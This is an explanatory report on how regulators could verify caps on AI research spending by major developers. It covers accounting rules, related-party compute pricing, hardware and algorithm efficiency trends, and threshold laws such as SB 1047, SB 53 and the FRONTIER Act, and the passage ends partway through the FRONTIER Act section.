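# Verifying limits on AI research and development spending by major developers

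## What a cap on AI research spending would limit, and what checking it requires

A cap on AI research spending is a legal or agreed limit on what a developer may spend over a set period to make its AI systems more capable. It would limit spending on the inputs to AI development (chips, staff and data) and leave the finished systems to other rules. Research and development (R&D) is work to gain new knowledge or to make new or better products, as distinct from running and selling existing ones. AI companies do both with the same chips and often with the same people, so a company's research spending depends partly on how it divides these shared costs.

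The practical reason to limit inputs is that nobody can measure what a model can do before it is trained, but the developer must pay for computing capacity and researchers beforehand. Those payments leave records, some of them held by other companies. The difficulty with any cap is that outsiders may not be able to turn these records into a figure they trust.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

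In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that its signers disagreed about what the tools should be. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The same month, state lawmakers sent a letter urging the companies to agree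 on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Neither the employees' statement nor Amodei's three steps would set a dollar limit on spending.

Later proposals were more specific, but they also did not limit spending. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation in November that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) described this as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build a more advanced one. Inspectors could check such a wait against a calendar, but it would not by itself stop a company from spending any amount of money on experiments with its older models during the wait.

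The proposal closest to a limit on inputs comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that considers the term "pacing" too vague to act on. Under its proposal, the government would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to shift compute and talent toward serving users, building applications or making AI safer. IFP does not propose a dollar cap either, but an official checking whether a company had moved its resources would need to know how much it spent on each activity before and after, which is the same information a cap requires.

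Competition gives companies a motive to understate that count. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as treating pacing, apart from the evaluators, as something for the whole industry to do together, and as warning investors that the business will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. Anthropic later unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Still, a company that believes the prospectus's warning about rivals would see a binding cap as a direct threat and would have a strong motive to look for ways to fit more research under it.

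### What the money buys

The largest item is compute, the processing done by AI chips. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The rest, up to $640 million, went to free access for the public.

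The next category is staff, of whom Anthropic had about 5,300 in the autumn of 2026. Data spending is harder to classify. A developer may buy data, pay people to write or grade it, or generate it with its own models, in which case the cost falls under compute. Research labour is also becoming a compute cost, because when a model writes code for an experiment, the company pays for chips where it would once have paid a salary. A cap that covered only wages, or only training runs, would miss work that had moved to another category.

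Even a perfect count of all this would measure progress in capability only indirectly. IFP lists several drivers of progress besides the scale of training, including better algorithms, better data, the software built around a model, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Each can raise capability without a matching rise in spending. Two developers with equal budgets may also end up with unequal amounts of computing because, as Anthropic's prospectus notes, compute bought at short notice typically costs more per unit. If the price of a unit of compute halved in a year, a cap fixed at $10 billion would allow twice as much research at the end of that year as at the start.

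Recent figures suggest that spending and progress in capability are only loosely linked. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks pointed to a faster trend in capability with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's spending against measures of the whole field. Steady progress may also require ever larger budgets. That would favour a cap, because a fixed budget would then slow progress, though nobody can yet say by how much.

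### From R&D to capability research

Governments already have a standard definition of R&D. It comes from the *Frascati Manual*, the handbook on which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) bases its research statistics. OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material* defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", which takes in knowledge of people, culture and society, and "to devise new applications of available knowledge". The manual divides R&D into basic research, applied research (original investigation with a specific practical aim) and experimental development. OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) then gives five criteria that an activity has to meet:

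- It is novel, in that it aims at new findings.
- It is creative, resting on ideas that are not obvious.
- Its outcome is uncertain: nobody knows beforehand whether it will work, or at what cost in time and money.
- It is systematic, which in practice means that someone plans it and keeps records.
- Its results are transferable and/or reproducible, so that others could use them or repeat the work.

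Some AI work is easy to sort with this list. An experiment with a new training method meets all five criteria, while answering a customer's question meets none of the important ones. Experimental development is harder to sort. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019), a guide to the term, warns against confusing it with product development, which is the whole path from a first idea to a product on sale. Experimental development is one possible stage on that path, and it ends when the work no longer meets the five criteria. For a new car, that stage might include testing an unproven technology for use in the vehicle.

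It is hard to say when the experimental development of an AI model ends. Pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data, is the most expensive part of building one. A developer may use a method it has already used at a smaller scale and still not know how capable the result will be. One accountant could classify the run as experimental development because the outcome is uncertain, while another could classify it as production because the method is settled and a product launch is already scheduled. That choice would determine whether billions of dollars count as research and development spending.

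Capability research, the part of AI R&D that makes systems more capable, is narrower than R&D under the Frascati definition. It covers experiments, data production, training and the AI labour that supports them. It excludes, for example, research on how to keep models under control, which can meet all five Frascati criteria as well as any capability experiment does. A cap on all R&D would also limit the safety work that Amodei wants to gain time for, so a cap meant to slow the pace of capability gains has to separate the two kinds of research. The Frascati criteria can't separate them because they concern the character of the work, not whether its result makes a model stronger or safer.

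A single result often advances both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, grew largely out of safety research and became a standard step in making chat models useful. Staff are no easier to classify than methods. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during its pretraining delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 other employees to follow, while smaller-scale internal research continued. Under a cap, the salaries of transferred staff could stop counting toward the limit on the day they moved, but payroll records could not show how much their work had changed.

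Compute raises the same problem on a larger scale. IFP suggests that companies break down their compute into pretraining, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, other later-stage training, research work such as generating synthetic data and designing experiments, and commercial inference (running trained models for customers). These categories are a workable first draft for a cap. But the company's own researchers also run models to write code and design experiments, and on the chips this looks much like serving a customer.

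### Definition, authentication and completeness

Checking a cap comes down to three tests, and a reported figure has to pass all of them.

**Definition** is a test of whether two competent accountants, working separately from the same facts, would put the same job in the same category under the rule. If they would not, a developer can choose the reading that suits it without breaking the rule.

**Authentication** means checking that the reported total matches the underlying records (contracts, payments, payroll, and logs of what the chips were doing) and that those records are real. A genuine invoice may still list an artificial price, so the checker must also assess whether the amount reflects what the resource was worth.

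**Completeness** means that the reported total includes all the spending that belongs in it. An auditor who starts from the developer's own list of projects can confirm every entry without discovering a project that was left off. To test for completeness, the auditor has to start from other evidence, perhaps suppliers' sales records, the power use of data centres or the accounts of affiliated companies.

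Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with some of this. He calls them the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable and compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. With employee-like access, they could see what a training job was for and whether the logs matched it. However, their remit as he describes it covers safety practice, incidents and the alignment of models, and he does not mention accounts. Evaluators at one company would also learn little about work at another. Little of the information needed to check a cap is public. IFP finds that no disclosure requirement covers the vast majority of the information it would like to see, including the breakdown of compute. It recommends that companies publish this information voluntarily and advises against a legal mandate, but a cap could hardly rely on voluntary figures.

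### An invented example

Suppose a law caps capability research at $10 billion a year. A developer spends $9 billion on research compute, valued at market prices, and $2 billion on research staff. Its true total of $11 billion is $1 billion over the cap. The developer can appear to comply in several ways without doing less research.

| What the developer does | Reported total | Test that the report fails |
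|---|---|---|
| Relabels $1 billion of training as customer service | $10.0 billion | Definition |
| Buys its research compute from a related party at 20% below market price | $9.2 billion | Authentication |
| Has an affiliate outside the report do $2 billion of the work | $9.0 billion | Completeness |

Relabelling works best when the work serves both research and customers. A developer might train a model on tasks drawn from one group of customers, record the cost as customer service, and then use the improvement in its next general model. If the rule does not specify how to classify such a run, the developer can plausibly defend its choice. But a developer that recorded an ordinary pretraining run as customer service would be falsifying its records, and authentication ought to catch that.

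The discount depends on the supplier being a related party, a company tied to the developer by ownership or control, because prices between such companies may not be market prices. Compute worth $9 billion appears in the books at $7.2 billion, though the contract is real and the payment matches it. A discount of little more than 11% would have been enough to bring the total under the cap. The supplier can recover the missing $1.8 billion by charging the developer more for the compute it uses to serve customers, which the cap does not cover. To correct for this, the checker would have to restate the purchase at market value, but compute has a range of market values. A buyer that commits for ten years can expect better terms than one that needs chips next month, so some of a 20% discount might be legitimate.

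Ownership ties like these are common in the industry. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Close to half of the $34 billion in costs reported for OpenAI in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. That figure comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary that relied on press reports of OpenAI's audited statement. Because of these ties, an auditor could not take the invoice as proof of value, though the ties are not evidence that any price is artificial.

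When an affiliate does the $2 billion of work, every number in the developer's report is still true. The spending appears in the affiliate's books, perhaps in another country, and the developer receives the results as a licence, a dataset or trained model weights. Checking the developer's report more carefully would not reveal this spending.

The developer can also combine these methods. If it relabels $1 billion of its compute, moves another $2 billion to the affiliate and buys the remaining $6 billion at the discount, it reports $4.8 billion of compute and $2 billion of staff, for a total of $6.8 billion. It could then report another $3.2 billion of research spending before reaching the cap, even though its actual spending already exceeds it.

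### Why a threshold is easier to check

Spending figures already appear in AI policy, mostly as thresholds above which duties begin. Unlike a cap, a threshold forbids nothing by itself. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a US federal law, would identify frontier developers by their annual spending on AI R&D and require them to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks.

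A threshold can work even when spending is measured poorly. The invented developer is far above $1 billion whether its total is the true $11 billion or the doctored $6.8 billion, so the duties apply either way. Precision matters only for companies near the threshold. An effective cap, however, would keep the largest developers close to the limit, where a 10% error in any year could decide whether a company has broken the law. That lawmakers find R&D spending good enough for a threshold is therefore weak evidence that it would be good enough for a cap.

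### The reversed incentive

Companies today mostly have reasons to report high R&D spending. Many governments give tax relief on R&D, so tax officials watch for companies that pass off routine work as research. The OECD notes that the 2015 edition of the Frascati Manual added guidance on measuring public support given through tax relief. Investors also tend to forgive losses from building future products more readily than losses from serving current customers. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers. If it had booked more of its shared compute as a cost of serving customers and less as research, that margin would have been thinner, but its operating loss would have been the same.

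A cap would give developers a reason to report low R&D spending. A developer that once argued for counting a training run as research would now argue that it was product work. The Frascati boundary between experimental development and product development, which is useful against inflated claims, would give the developer grounds to stop counting work as R&D early. Auditors used to checking whether each item in the R&D total belongs there would have to search the other cost lines for research the developer had left out.

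The two incentives can conflict, which helps the checker. A company that claimed $11 billion of R&D for tax purposes and reported $9 billion under the cap would have to explain the gap, and a sharp fall in reported research in the year a cap took effect would deserve a close look. Some of the gap would be legitimate, because tax law and the cap would define research differently and safety work might count for one and not the other. A developer could also give up the tax relief to avoid the discrepancy. If the relief were worth 10 cents on the dollar, hiding $1 billion of research would cost $100 million, which a company afraid of falling behind its rivals might willingly pay.

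## What audited company accounts show about AI research spending

Public companies report what they spend on R&D, and outside auditors examine the accounts that contain the figure. The accounts give a credible total for R&D as a whole, and a few show how much of it went on compute. They are not precise enough for a regulator to enforce a cap by reading annual reports, because they do not separate capability research from other R&D and they record compute at prices that can differ widely between developers.

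### How accounting rules define R&D

US companies account for research and development under Topic 730 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 730). ASC 730 defines research as a planned search for new knowledge, and development as turning that knowledge into a plan or design for a new or much improved product or process. A company must expense almost all of this work, deducting its full cost from profit in the period when the work happens. It must also disclose the year's total, but ASC 730 does not require it to break that down by project or purpose.

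Separate US rules for software sometimes let a company capitalise the cost of building a program, which means recording the cost as an asset and charging it against profit over several later years. For software that a company sells, capitalising starts once the company has shown that the product is technically feasible. Different tests apply to software that the company runs on its own machines, such as a model that customers use over the internet. These rules predate training runs that cost billions of dollars, so applying them to such a run takes judgement.

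Most countries outside the US use international standards, and the relevant one is International Accounting Standard 38 (IAS 38). Under IAS 38, a company expenses all research but must capitalise development once it can show that the project is technically feasible, that it intends to finish the project and has the resources to do so, that it can use or sell the result, that the result will probably bring in money, and that it can measure the cost reliably.

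Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on the same kind of training run. One expenses it and reports $1 billion of R&D that year. The other decides that the run meets the tests in IAS 38, capitalises it and spreads the cost over four years, so only $250 million appears as an expense in the first year. A cap on R&D expense would therefore count $750 million less for the second developer that year. A regulator could correct for this by adding capitalised development back in, because companies have to disclose it.

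Share-based pay also distorts reported R&D spending. Companies count the value of shares given to researchers as part of R&D, usually at the share price on the day of the grant. A developer whose valuation tripled could therefore report much higher R&D spending with the same number of researchers. A regulator would have to decide whether to count this pay. Leaving it out would let a developer stay under the cap by paying its researchers in shares.

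### How chips and data centres reach the R&D line

A developer that rents compute from a cloud company records the expense when it receives the service, so the expense falls close in time to the research. It records the share used for research as R&D and the share used to serve paying customers as cost of revenue, the direct cost of what the company sells.

Chips that a company can use for more than one project count as equipment, so the company records them as an asset and charges part of their price each year as depreciation. Only the depreciation on chips used for research is included in reported R&D expense. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026) reports that more than half of SpaceX's $20.74 billion of capital spending in 2025 went to its AI business, which it gained by acquiring xAI, the maker of the Grok models. If SpaceX spread $10.4 billion of that evenly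 over five years, it would record about $2.1 billion of depreciation in each full year, even though it could use all of the equipment from the start.

The length of that period is an estimate. In 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its servers to five and a half years and expected this to cut its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. At about the same time, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Both choices were legitimate, but a developer could fit more research under a spending cap by assuming that its chips would last longer.

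Some leases also keep part of the cost of compute out of reported R&D. Anthropic has agreed to lease equipment from the chip company Broadcom for about $161.2 billion in rent "excluding interest", according to Tom's Hardware. When a lease works much like a purchase on credit, US accounting rules split its cost into depreciation of the equipment and interest on the debt. Companies normally report that interest below operating expenses, so it would not appear in R&D.

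### What an auditor's opinion covers

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements as a whole, not each line separately, are presented fairly "in all material respects" under the accounting rules. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor tests samples of transactions and the company's internal controls rather than tracing every payment.

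An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Auditors often begin with a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. For companies that make losses, they may use something like 0.5% to 1% of revenue or total costs. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, so 0.5% to 1% would be $170 million to $340 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023 and one of the world's best at the time, cost more than $100 million to train. An auditor of OpenAI might therefore reasonably tolerate an error larger than the cost of training GPT-4.

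The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, advises companies and auditors to judge an accounting error by more than its size, including whether it hides a breach of a legal requirement. Under a binding cap, a small error in R&D spending would matter more at a company near its limit, and the auditor would have to check that figure more closely. But moving $340 million from R&D to cost of revenue would leave OpenAI's loss unchanged and would lower the share of revenue left after direct costs only from about 43% to 40%, which investors might accept.

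The SEC does not certify that the numbers in a company's filings are accurate. Anthropic states on the cover of its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, as US companies are required to do. SEC staff review filings and ask questions about them, but investors rely on the auditor and the threat of lawsuits to keep the numbers accurate.

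Annual accounts also arrive late. Listed companies in the US publish quarterly figures, as in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), but auditors only review these, with much less testing than in an audit. Compute spending can change a great deal in one quarter. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined. A developer could use up a year's spending allowance in a few months, well before an auditor signed the accounts.

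Existing auditing standards allow auditors to examine a single item, such as a schedule of research costs, and to set materiality for that item alone. For a $10 billion cap, they might use a tolerance of $50 million. Such an audit would still need a written definition of which costs belong in the schedule, and no accounting standard currently defines capability research.

### The accounts that exist

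SpaceX publicly filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 20 May 2026 and sold its shares in June. Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus on 26 October. OpenAI has filed confidentially and has not published a prospectus. Hindustan Times reports that the company has postponed its listing until 2027. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, published prospectuses in Hong Kong before listing there in January 2026.

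Zhipu's accounts come closest to providing the information a spending cap would need. Its R&D expenses rose from 84.4 million yuan in 2022 to 528.9 million in 2023 and 2.2 billion in 2024, according to GMT8 Press' *Wisdom Map submits application* (2025). In the first half of 2025 they were 1.59 billion yuan. NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post that cites pages of the prospectus, found that compute grew from 17% of R&D expenses in 2022 to 72% in the first half of 2025. Multiplying the reported totals by those shares gives research compute spending of about 14 million yuan in 2022 and about 1.15 billion in the first half of 2025.

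Zhipu's compute spending is easy to see partly because the company rents all its compute, so the spending appears as a fee. Later reports give less detail on the trend. R&D spending rose 44.9% in 2025 to 3.18 billion yuan, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The article attributes the growth to staff costs, including share-based pay, and to computing fees for developing Zhipu's models. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) reports R&D spending of 2.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 36.6% from a year earlier.

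MiniMax spent $189 million on R&D in 2024, according to saranormous's online summary of the company's filing. Taibo links the growth in its R&D spending in 2025 to service expenses for training. Both companies' accounts link a rise in R&D spending to rented compute, but training fees can cover safety research as well as capability research.

Anthropic is a much larger company, and its accounts show less clearly how its spending is divided. R&D World gives its R&D for the first half of 2026 as $9.74 billion. Tom's Hardware puts research and internal compute at $5.93 billion or more, which would be at least 61% of that total and leave at most about $3.8 billion for staff, data and everything else. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. An auditor can check that the company applies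 its method consistently, but readers of the prospectus can't tell whether another reasonable method would move a billion dollars from one line to another.

OpenAI's R&D expense was $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to leaked audited financial documents seen by the journalist Ed Zitron. He published the figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) and reports that the Financial Times independently verified them. Of the 2025 expense, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models, though the documents label it only as research and development.

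| Developer | Period | R&D expense | Visible part of R&D spent on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | First half of 2025 | 1.59 billion yuan | About 72% (NueFunnel) |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $9.74 billion | At least 61%, from an outside estimate (Tom's Hardware) |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $19.18 billion | 55% went to Microsoft, probably mostly for compute (Zitron) |

The largest technology companies do not list AI research spending separately in their accounts. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of R&D for 2024 and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Each figure covers all of the company's products, including phones and self-driving cars at Alphabet and headsets at Meta. Microsoft also reports a single R&D figure. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models separately from its main business segments, but combines it with corporate expenses. From these accounts, an outsider could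 not tell whether Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, had spent $5 billion or $15 billion on capability research.

A new US rule will require public companies to break their main expense lines into categories that include employee pay and depreciation, for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. This will show how much of Alphabet's R&D spending is wages and how much is depreciation of equipment it owns. Rented compute is not a required category, so a developer that relies on cloud companies could still leave that spending among the expenses it does not itemize. The rule also does not require companies to separate AI research from other research.

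### Estimates of how OpenAI divides its compute

Before the leak, the best public picture of OpenAI's research spending was an outside estimate published by Epoch AI in 2025. It put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $7 billion, of which about $5 billion went to R&D and about $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the R&D compute supported experiments, trial runs and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

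Epoch AI took the totals from press reports about OpenAI's finances. It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, using known or guessed values for the number of chips and the length of each run. Those estimates have wide ranges because OpenAI had not published either number for its main models. The conclusion that final runs took a minority of research compute is more reliable than any single figure, because it would hold even if the estimates for the final runs were far too low.

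The leaked accounts are consistent with this estimate but do not confirm it. If OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, the remaining $2.8 billion of its reported R&D went to staff and other costs, which is plausible for a company of its size. Its cost of revenue was $2.65 billion, which could include $2 billion of compute. The accounts do not separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs. The split matters for a cap because a rule limited to final runs would have missed most of the spending.

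Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, of which OpenAI booked $10.59 billion as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. R&D made up about 62% of the bill, compared with about 71% of all compute in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. This difference does not establish a decline, because the 2025 figure covers one supplier and may include services other than compute, while the 2024 figure came from press reports. Anthropic's share in the first half of 2026, at 66% or more, lies between the two.

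These estimates help show where a cap would apply, but they could not establish whether a developer had exceeded it, because the choice of method alone can change the result by more than a billion dollars.

### Prices between related parties

All of these figures depend on what each developer pays for a unit of compute, and many developers buy from their own investors or make the equipment themselves.

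US accounting rules require companies to disclose significant transactions with related parties, and forbid them to claim that such a deal was on market terms unless they can support the claim. The auditor checks that the company has identified and disclosed these deals properly, but does not give an opinion that the price was fair. The company does not have to restate the deal at a market price. An auditor could therefore approve accounts in which a developer had bought all its research compute at a discount from an investor.

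An investor may not count as a related party. The US definition includes owners of more than 10% of a company's votes and others with significant influence over it. According to the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic has a class of shares without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A supplier could own a valuable stake in these shares without meeting the 10% test, although it might still meet the broader test of influence. A spending cap would need its own definition of a related party, based on economic interest as well as votes.

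Cloud credits are one common difficulty. When a cloud company invests in a developer partly by promising computing services, the two sides have to put a dollar value on those services. If the developer books credits at their list price of $1 billion, but a large customer could have bought the same compute for $700 million, it overstates its research spending by $300 million relative to market value. If the two sides agree on an unusually low rate, the developer understates its spending. Suppliers can also give developers shares as part of a compute deal. In 2025, the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI deployed its chips. That right works like a discount on the chips, but its value depends on AMD's share price.

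Companies that design their own chips pay a different price from those that buy or rent them. Google records what it costs to have its TPUs (its AI chips) made and installed, and spreads that cost over their working lives. Anthropic rents the same kind of chip at a price that includes the suppliers' profit. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used in AI, has in recent years kept roughly 70 to 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products. A developer that could make an equivalent chip at cost would therefore get considerably more research out of a $10 billion cap, even after paying its own designers.

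SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows how the recorded cost of computing can depend on who uses the machine. The Decoder reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute through May 2029. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculated that this rent would cover twice the disclosed cost of the equipment in 2.2 months. Such a short payback suggests that the disclosed figure left out part of the cost, so the true gap between cost and rent is probably smaller. Still, when SpaceX trains Grok on its own chips, its accounts record depreciation, power and staff, while Anthropic's accounts would record the market rent for training Claude on the same chips. The same experiment would therefore use up much more of Anthropic's allowance than of SpaceX's.

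SpaceX (2026) tells investors that owning its infrastructure lets it train models at lower cost. A cap set in dollars would therefore allow it to do more research than a developer with higher costs. A regulator could correct for this by valuing all compute at a standard rate per chip-hour, but it would then need records of chip use that financial accounts do not contain.

Hong Kong's listing rules look more promising. They require a company to set an annual cap on continuing purchases from a connected party, such as a large shareholder. Independent directors review the terms each year, and the auditor reports whether the total exceeded the cap. MiniMax buys cloud services from Alibaba under an agreement of this kind. Auditors can therefore check a spending limit on compute, at least for one supplier and one contract. But the rules exist to stop insiders from overcharging the company, so the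 directors only have to confirm that the terms are normal "or better". A purchase far below the market price would pass, though that is the kind of deal a developer would use to get around a research cap.

### What a fixed $10 billion buys after two years

Even with perfect accounts and fair prices, a constant cap would loosen each year as computing got cheaper and algorithms improved.

Epoch AI's study of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 found that computing power per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or about every 2.1 years for the chips that AI researchers commonly used. A later study by its researchers, covering language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

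If the two trends are independent, their effects multiply. After 24 months, each dollar buys 2^(24/h) times as much compute, and each unit of compute does as much work as 2^(24/a) units did at the start, where h is the doubling time for hardware and a is the halving time for algorithms, both in months.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubling time | 30 months | 30 months | 25 months |
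| Algorithm halving time | 14 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Gain from hardware | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Gain from algorithms | 3.3 times | 8 times | 28 times |
| What $10 billion buys, at the starting cost | $57 billion | $140 billion | $540 billion |

In the middle case, after two years, a developer that kept to a $10 billion cap could do work that would have cost $140 billion when the cap began. Most of the gain, and nearly all of the uncertainty, comes from improvements in algorithms.

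The hardware trend may be too optimistic during a shortage. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. If prices stayed flat for two years, the slow case would fall to $33 billion, which would still more than triple what the cap allows.

The algorithmic estimate also has weaknesses. It measures the savings when developers repeat an earlier result, and these may be smaller for work at the frontier. It also comes from a period when research budgets were growing quickly. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, so a cap that reduced experiments could slow the trend. However, developers outside the cap would continue to find and publish methods. Recent falls in the cost of running models are consistent with this trend. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40%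 less per task than Opus 5, though part of that was a price cut and the figure covers customers' use rather than research.

To hold compute constant, a regulator would have to lower a $10 billion cap to about $5.7 billion after two years. To offset better algorithms as well, it would have to lower the cap to about $700 million in the middle case, with a full range of $180 million to $1.8 billion. A developer's accounts could show whether it had stayed within any of these caps, but a regulator couldn't use them to choose the right cap because they don't measure algorithmic progress.

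## Laws and proposals that use development cost, compute or research spending as a threshold

Since 2024, lawmakers have drafted rules that apply only to the largest AI developers or the most powerful models. Some rules identify these by the number of operations used in training, others by the cost of compute, and one bill in Congress by everything a company spends on AI development. These tests come close to defining capability research, which no accounting standard does. None of the rules limits spending, but a cap would need a similar definition.

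### From training cost to revenue

California's SB 1047 was the first prominent attempt in the US to set such a threshold. It covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. It also covered a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

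SB 1047 valued compute at the average market price of cloud services when training began. A developer that bought compute from an investor at a discount, or made its own chips, would have used the same price as everyone else. A spending cap could use the same rule, though SB 1047 left developers to work out the price themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

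Later state laws kept the compute test but replaced training cost with revenue. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and effective from January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act used SB 1047's $100 million cost test and added a lower test, $5 million in compute costs, for models made by distillation. CSIS attributes the lower test to worries about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Legislators later replaced both cost tests with California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2026, Illinois approved a similar law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation of models.

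Revenue is easy to check because auditors already examine it, but it measures sales rather than research spending. A company that spent $5 billion of its investors' money on research and sold nothing would escape the main duties in California. Michigan's HB 4668 comes closer to measuring a research budget. It would cover a developer whose compute spending exceeded $5 million on a model and $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. The yearly total would include at least some of the earlier work that makes a cheap final training run possible. The bill is still at an early stage.

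The European Union's AI Act has a threshold for training compute but none for spending. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of knowing that it will. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

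| Rule | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Training compute and its cost at market prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Training compute and yearly revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Training compute and yearly revenue | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| HB 4668 (Michigan) | Compute spending on one model and on all models over 12 months | Early stage |
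| AI Act (EU) | Training compute | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Training compute, plus revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | In committee when last reported |

### How the FRONTIER Act defines AI spending

The FRONTIER Act is a bill to set national safety rules for the most advanced AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a much longer June draft. That draft defined large developers by annual revenue above $500 million, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The July text added a spending test.

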